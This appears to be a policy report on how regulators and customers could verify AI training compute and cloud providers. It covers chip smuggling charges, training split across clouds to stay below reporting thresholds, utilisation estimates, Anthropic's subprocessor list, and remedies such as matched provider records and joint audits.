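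In October 2025, The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed was helping Chinese companies sidestep the controls. Singapore's police said they were investigating Megaspeed for breaches of local law. Senator Cotton's office published a letter asking the department to look into the company's ownership. None of these inquiries is a finding of guilt.

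U.S. prosecutors then brought criminal charges in an indictment on 8 December 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The defendants are Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, and two former officials of an American server maker, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang. Prosecutors accuse each of conspiring to violate export law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the defendants.

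Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia technology. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the conspirators allegedly kept non-working replicas of the servers to show to US inspectors after the real ones had gone to China.

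If the allegations are true, examining Megaspeed's ownership would not have caught the scheme, because the orders were placed in another company's name. An inspector counting servers would also have missed it, since the replicas brought the total to the right number. Requiring each chip to sign a fresh random number would have exposed the replicas immediately, which is an argument for combining inspections with attestation and location checks.

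The November rule would have treated Megaspeed differently, because any company in Singapore without an American parent now needs a licence for advanced chips, whoever its shareholders are. BIS would therefore see the order in advance and could ask about the money, the buildings and the customers, instead of relying on the seller to identify the ultimate owner. However, the exemption for American companies gives smugglers more reason to order through a front company in the United States.

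## Where checks fail when work is split between providers

A regulator can correctly identify a cloud provider's customer and still see only part of what that customer is doing, for example when a developer builds and launches one model using four providers.

| When | What the developer does | Provider | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Pretrains the model | Cloud A | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
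| January to March | Uses an older model to write practice problems and answers, as training data | Cloud C | 0.3 × 10²⁶ |
| April to June | Runs reinforcement learning on the new model | Cloud B | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| From July | Serves the model | Clouds A and D | Not part of training |

The developer has done nothing improper, and may simply have taken whatever capacity it could get each quarter. None of the four providers has to know about the others, and only the developer has all four contracts.

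### What each check would find

If someone investigated this developer in August, the usual checks would give the following results.

| Check | What it would find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subprocessor list | Clouds A and D | Clouds B and C, unless the training data included customers' personal data |
| SOC 2 report | Cloud A, if it already served older models | Cloud D, if it joined after the audit period; probably B and C |
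| A bank's register under DORA | Clouds A and D at most | Who trained the model |
| Region log | The country where the model answered | Whether A or D ran it |
| Company filings | Contracts large enough to be material | What each contract was for |
| Satellite images | Sites that could hold the machines | The tenant and the model |
| Tests of the model's answers | At best, the type of chip | All of the training; also A or D, if they use the same chips |
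| Attestation | Genuine chips running approved software | Clouds B and C, unless their chips signed records at the time |
| Know-your-customer checks | One customer, in four separate files | The total |

Most of these checks concern serving, so they often identify Clouds A and D but rarely B and C. If the developer has also announced a training partnership with Cloud A, a customer could easily conclude that A did all the training. The list and the announcement would both be accurate, but half of the training operations took place elsewhere.

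Providers might not recognise their part in training. Cloud C ran a finished model to answer requests, which is technically serving, but the requests came from the developer's own programs and the answers became training data. Cloud B's machines also spent much of their time generating answers. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference using data they already have, but they list deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying and verifying computing workloads as open problems. If Cloud C recorded its job as serving, a regulator who added up every provider's training records would get 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 1.8 × 10²⁶.

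Fingerprints of the weights could connect some of the stages. The file that leaves Cloud A in March should have the same fingerprint as the file that arrives at Cloud B in April. But Cloud C produced text rather than weights, so a verifier would also need a fingerprint of that dataset and evidence that Cloud B's machines trained on it. Clouds A and D may then serve quantized copies, whose fingerprints differ from the original's. The developer would have to document each conversion, and the verifier would have to repeat some.

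### A run that no provider reports

Suppose the law requires cloud providers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer splits a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations between three providers, with 0.9 × 10²⁶ on Cloud A, 0.6 × 10²⁶ on Cloud B and 0.3 × 10²⁶ on Cloud C. Each share is below the threshold, so the regulator receives no reports about a run almost twice that size. This can happen even if nobody lies and the developer didn't split the work to avoid attention.

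Laws that put the duty on the developer don't have this gap. California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which gives at least 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations here, whichever providers did the work. A recital of the EU AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic training data, which brings the total to 1.8 × 10²⁶. The developer is therefore above both laws' thresholds. However, asking cloud providers was meant to give the regulator a second source, and in this case it has only the developer's own account.

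Lowering the threshold for providers would help. At 10²⁵ operations, all three would have to report, and the developer would need at least 18 providers to avoid any reports. But about 9,600 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of it, would reach that threshold in a month, so the regulator would also receive reports about many more customers. The regulator would still have to work out that three of the reports concerned the same model, which is difficult if the developer signed the contracts through different subsidiaries.

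Another option is to have providers report each large customer's total computing use every month instead of individual runs. Providers already need much of this information for billing, and they wouldn't have to decide which jobs were training or which belonged together. The export rule that Morrison Foerster analysed already adds up a customer's access across linked data centres, but three unrelated cloud providers would each count only the access they supplied.

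### How far apart the parts of a training run can be

Splitting training by stage is technically easy, because the developer only has to move the weights once between stages. An ordinary 10-gigabit link can transfer a trillion-weight model of 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes, so distance hardly matters.

Splitting a single stage is harder. In the usual method, each site trains on a different part of the data, and the sites combine their changes to the weights after every step. Suppose each step takes 20 seconds to compute, and two sites exchange 2 terabytes over a link that carries 1 terabit a second. The exchange takes 16 seconds, so the chips are idle 44% of the time unless they can do other work during it. If the sites exchange changes only every 100 steps, the idle time falls below 1%. Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. Its main risk is that the copies of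 the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

Large developers now train across several sites. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in several data centres at once, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater site in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, roughly 1,100 km away, so that training jobs could run across both.

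*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Colossus 1 contains H100, H200 and GB200 chips, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity*. If the sites combine their changes to the model after every training step, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Two rival clouds would probably have even less in common than SpaceX's own sites, and neither would have much reason to build a fast private link to the other.

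Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because machines that only generate answers need little more than an occasional updated copy of the weights. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights trained this way. Volunteers' computers around the world generated the answers, and a central group of machines updated the weights. Cloud B's part of the example could therefore involve several more companies, most of which would see only a model answering questions.

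The evidence suggests that regulators should worry most about developers using different providers for different stages of the work. This takes little effort, and developers have ordinary business reasons to do it. Splitting one large pretraining run between rival clouds looks possible, but it would take a lot of engineering just to stay below a threshold.

### Balancing the operations

A regulator can also estimate the total from the hardware. For each provider, the calculation is:

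operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The regulator adds up the results for all the providers and compares the sum with the developer's declared total.

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is 40%. The total is 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

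The regulator can get the number of chips and the dates from contracts and invoices, but utilisation is much harder to establish. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and other runs can fall outside that range. If the regulator knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the total could be from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

That range is wide enough to hide a second model. Suppose the developer declares a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and secretly does another of 3 × 10²⁵ on the same chips. The declared run implies 33% utilisation, but the true figure is 41%. Both are plausible, so the regulator has no reason to object, even though the secret run is three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

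Providers' records of how busy the chips were would narrow the range. If they showed utilisation between 38% and 42%, the total would be between about 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁶, and a declared total of 1.3 × 10²⁶ would clearly be too low. But a chip can look busy while doing little useful arithmetic, so the regulator would need more detailed measurements than the load figures most operators watch.

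With several providers, the regulator has to estimate utilisation separately for each task. Chips usually get less useful arithmetic done when a model is generating text, because the model produces one token at a time and the chips often wait for data from memory. The table shows one set of figures that fits the four-cloud example, with the same type of chip throughout.

| Provider | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Operations | Range if utilisation is 10 points lower or higher |
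|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 30,000 | 87 | 40% | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 to 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Cloud B | 40,000 | 69 | 25% | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 to 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Cloud C | 25,000 | 69 | 20% | 0.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.1 to 0.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Total | | | | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 to 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

The total could be off by a third in either direction. If the three errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the range would shrink to roughly 1.4 to 2.2 × 10²⁶. The regulator can't rely on the errors cancelling out, because a developer trying to mislead it would understate its utilisation at all three clouds.

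For pretraining, the regulator can also check the developer's figure against the model's size and training data. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight for each token, counting only the weights the model uses for that token, which in many models is only some of them. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹², or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Cloud A's share. Reinforcement learning has no equally simple rule, since the total depends on how many answers the model generates and how long they are.

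Even if a developer reports honestly, the balance will leave a large remainder, because developers also use their chips for experiments, failed runs and serving. A developer could label a secret run as experiments. The regulator would have to examine some of the jobs labelled this way, because the arithmetic only limits how large a secret run could be.

### Anthropic's list and its suppliers

A name missing from Anthropic's subprocessor list is hard to interpret. The July 2026 copy from ConductAtlas listed only three general cloud providers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic sub processors* still listed the same three in mid-October. But several other suppliers appear in company filings and announcements.

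| Supplier | Where the deal appears | On the list? | Possible reason if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Anthropic's prospectus | Yes | |
| SpaceX | Both companies' filings | No | Serves only consumer accounts, or handles no customer data |
| Nscale | Both companies' filings | No | Has yet to deliver most of the capacity |
| Broadcom | Both companies' filings | No | Supplies equipment without handling data |
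| Akamai | Akamai's filings | No | Unclear |
| CoreWeave | CoreWeave's press releases and investor presentation | No | Unclear |

None of these absences shows that Anthropic has broken a promise. There are at least five innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may use the supplier's machines only for training, with no customer data.
- The supplier may handle no personal data that Anthropic processes for business customers. Anthropic limited the 2024 version of its list to data of that kind.
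- The supplier may not have delivered the capacity yet.
- The supplier may rent its machines to a cloud that is already on the list.
- Anthropic may have added the supplier since October.

Late delivery probably explains Nscale's absence. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's annual commitment is about 23 times Nscale's annual revenue, which suggests that Nscale had delivered little or none of the capacity in the period that revenue covers. Much of Anthropic's other capacity has also yet to be delivered. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or on rights to terminate. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027.

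SpaceX is different because it is already delivering. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Training alone doesn't explain SpaceX's absence well either. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that this deal and others made higher limits possible for Claude Code and for the API, which businesses use. It doubled one Claude Code limit for Team and Enterprise plans as well as consumer plans.

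But this doesn't show that business customers' data went to Colossus. TechInformed reported that the capacity was for Pro and Max subscribers, who have consumer accounts. If Anthropic moved those subscribers' requests to Colossus, that would have freed machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft for its business customers. It could then have raised the API limits without sending any API requests to SpaceX. No published document confirms this explanation, but it fits the list, the announcement and the press report.

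Anthropic's list doesn't include SpaceX, although it includes some suppliers that work only on consumer accounts, such as Persona and Yoti. The GDPR's rules on subprocessors don't require Anthropic to list a company that handles only data for which Anthropic is the controller. A business customer that wants to know whether SpaceX processes any of its personal data should ask Anthropic in writing.

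### Failover, sublet machines and changes between audits

Developers that serve models from several clouds can redirect requests to another cloud when one fails. This is called failover, and it can break a promise about which provider will be used without anyone deciding to break it. Suppose a hospital's contract says that only Cloud D will process its requests, and Cloud D loses power. The developer can reject the hospital's requests or send them to Cloud A. Failover software will send them to Cloud A unless an engineer has programmed an exception.

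Six hours is about 0.8% of October. If the hospital's requests were spread evenly over the month, an auditor who checked 25 of them at random would have about an 18% chance of finding one that went to Cloud A. The auditor would be much more likely to find one by looking up Cloud D's outages first and checking requests from those hours. A hospital that cares more about the provider than about continuous service should ask for its requests to fail when Cloud D is down, and test this before an outage.

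Checks can also miss a company whose machines are sublet. Some of Cloud D's chips may belong to another company, E, just as Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from others. The developer's invoice and subprocessor list would both show Cloud D. If D excludes E from its audit under the carve-out method, a customer would need to already know about E to ask for E's report.

Subletting can also distort the balance. If D and E both report the same 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the regulator will count them twice. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, that adds about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations that never took place, as much as the secret run in the earlier example. To avoid this, the regulator could count chips by serial number, or count only those reported by the company that rents directly to the developer.

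Shared sites also make it easy to overcount. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, according to the passage Willison quoted, so a regulator who attributed the whole site to Anthropic would include SpaceX's own work.

Developers can also change suppliers faster than auditors report. Rijo reported from the amended prospectus that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Sean put its total bill for computing and infrastructure that quarter at $9.9 billion, so about half of the spending was on capacity without a multi-year commitment. Anthropic could start and stop using some of that capacity between two annual audits.

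Public documents can contain little detail about these arrangements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX did not file its Anthropic agreements with the SEC and defended that decision by citing the 90-day exit. Under the June terms, either side could first have given notice in about August 2026, so a customer relying on those terms would have expected Anthropic to be able to leave Colossus months earlier than it actually can.

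### Task reports, matched records and a joint auditor

The simplest remedy is for developers to report by task and provider. For each model, the developer would list which providers handled pretraining, reinforcement learning, data generation and serving, and in which regions and months. In the example, Clouds B and C would appear in the report, and customers would know that Cloud A had two jobs. This would take little extra work, because a developer needs these records to run its business.

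The developer would lose some secrecy, though. A sudden increase in reinforcement learning could tell competitors that a new model was coming, and suppliers could see how much the developer depended on each of them. Forlini reported that Anthropic has already warned investors about what its suppliers could learn. Publishing training locations only after a model's release, or leaving out the amounts, would reduce the problem. Customers need current information mainly about serving. But the developer would still write these reports itself, so it could leave out Cloud C if it wanted to hide it.

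A regulator could catch that omission by matching the developer's records with the providers'. Each provider would report how many chip-hours it had supplied to each large customer, and the developer would report how many it had received from each provider. If the developer left out Cloud C, the regulator would see this:

| Provider | Chip-hours the provider reported | Chip-hours the developer reported | Difference |
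|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 62.6 million | 62.6 million | None |
| Cloud B | 66.2 million | 66.2 million | None |
| Cloud C | 41.4 million | None | 41.4 million |

The comparison doesn't depend on utilisation, so the gap is obvious. The regulator can then ask Cloud C what kind of job ran and ask the developer why it left Cloud C out. This seems the best remedy for threshold splitting, because to avoid detection the developer would have to persuade Cloud C to give a false report as well.

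Matching requires real names, so a regulator would need the legal identity of each customer and its subsidiaries. SpaceX's quarterly report lists Anthropic as "Customer B", and outsiders found that only four of 18 ties between Anthropic and its partners were named by both sides. The regulator would also need reports from companies that supply their own computing, such as Google and SpaceX. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company shouldn't escape oversight by classing its use as internal. The partners that run Anthropic's leased data centres would have to report too. Providers in countries outside the scheme would still be missing, so a developer could hide Cloud C by choosing a provider in one of those countries.

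The main drawback of collecting every provider's figures in one place is that the regulator would know when every large developer was training and how much computing it used. Competitors, foreign governments and investors would all value that information. Encryption could let the regulator compute a developer's total without seeing each provider's figure, which would be enough to enforce a threshold. But if that total didn't match the developer's own figure, the regulator wouldn't know which provider to ask about.

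The third possibility is for one auditor to examine the developer and all four clouds over the same dates. The auditor could follow the weights from Cloud A to Cloud B and on to the machines that serve them, and check Cloud D's outages against the routing records. This would deal with the carve-outs and mismatched periods that make separate SOC 2 reports hard to combine. It would also suit customers better than a government scheme, because the auditor could confirm a particular promise, such as the hospital's, without giving them the underlying records.

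Getting everyone to agree to a shared auditor would be difficult. Large clouds seldom take part in a customer's audit, and Cloud A might refuse to admit an auditor who would visit Cloud B the following week. The developer would probably have to make access a condition when it signs each contract, and a developer that urgently needs chips has little leverage to insist. The auditor's staff would also learn the capacity and customers of several competing companies. They could keep those details out of their report, but all five companies would have to trust one firm, where a single leak could expose confidential information about all of them.
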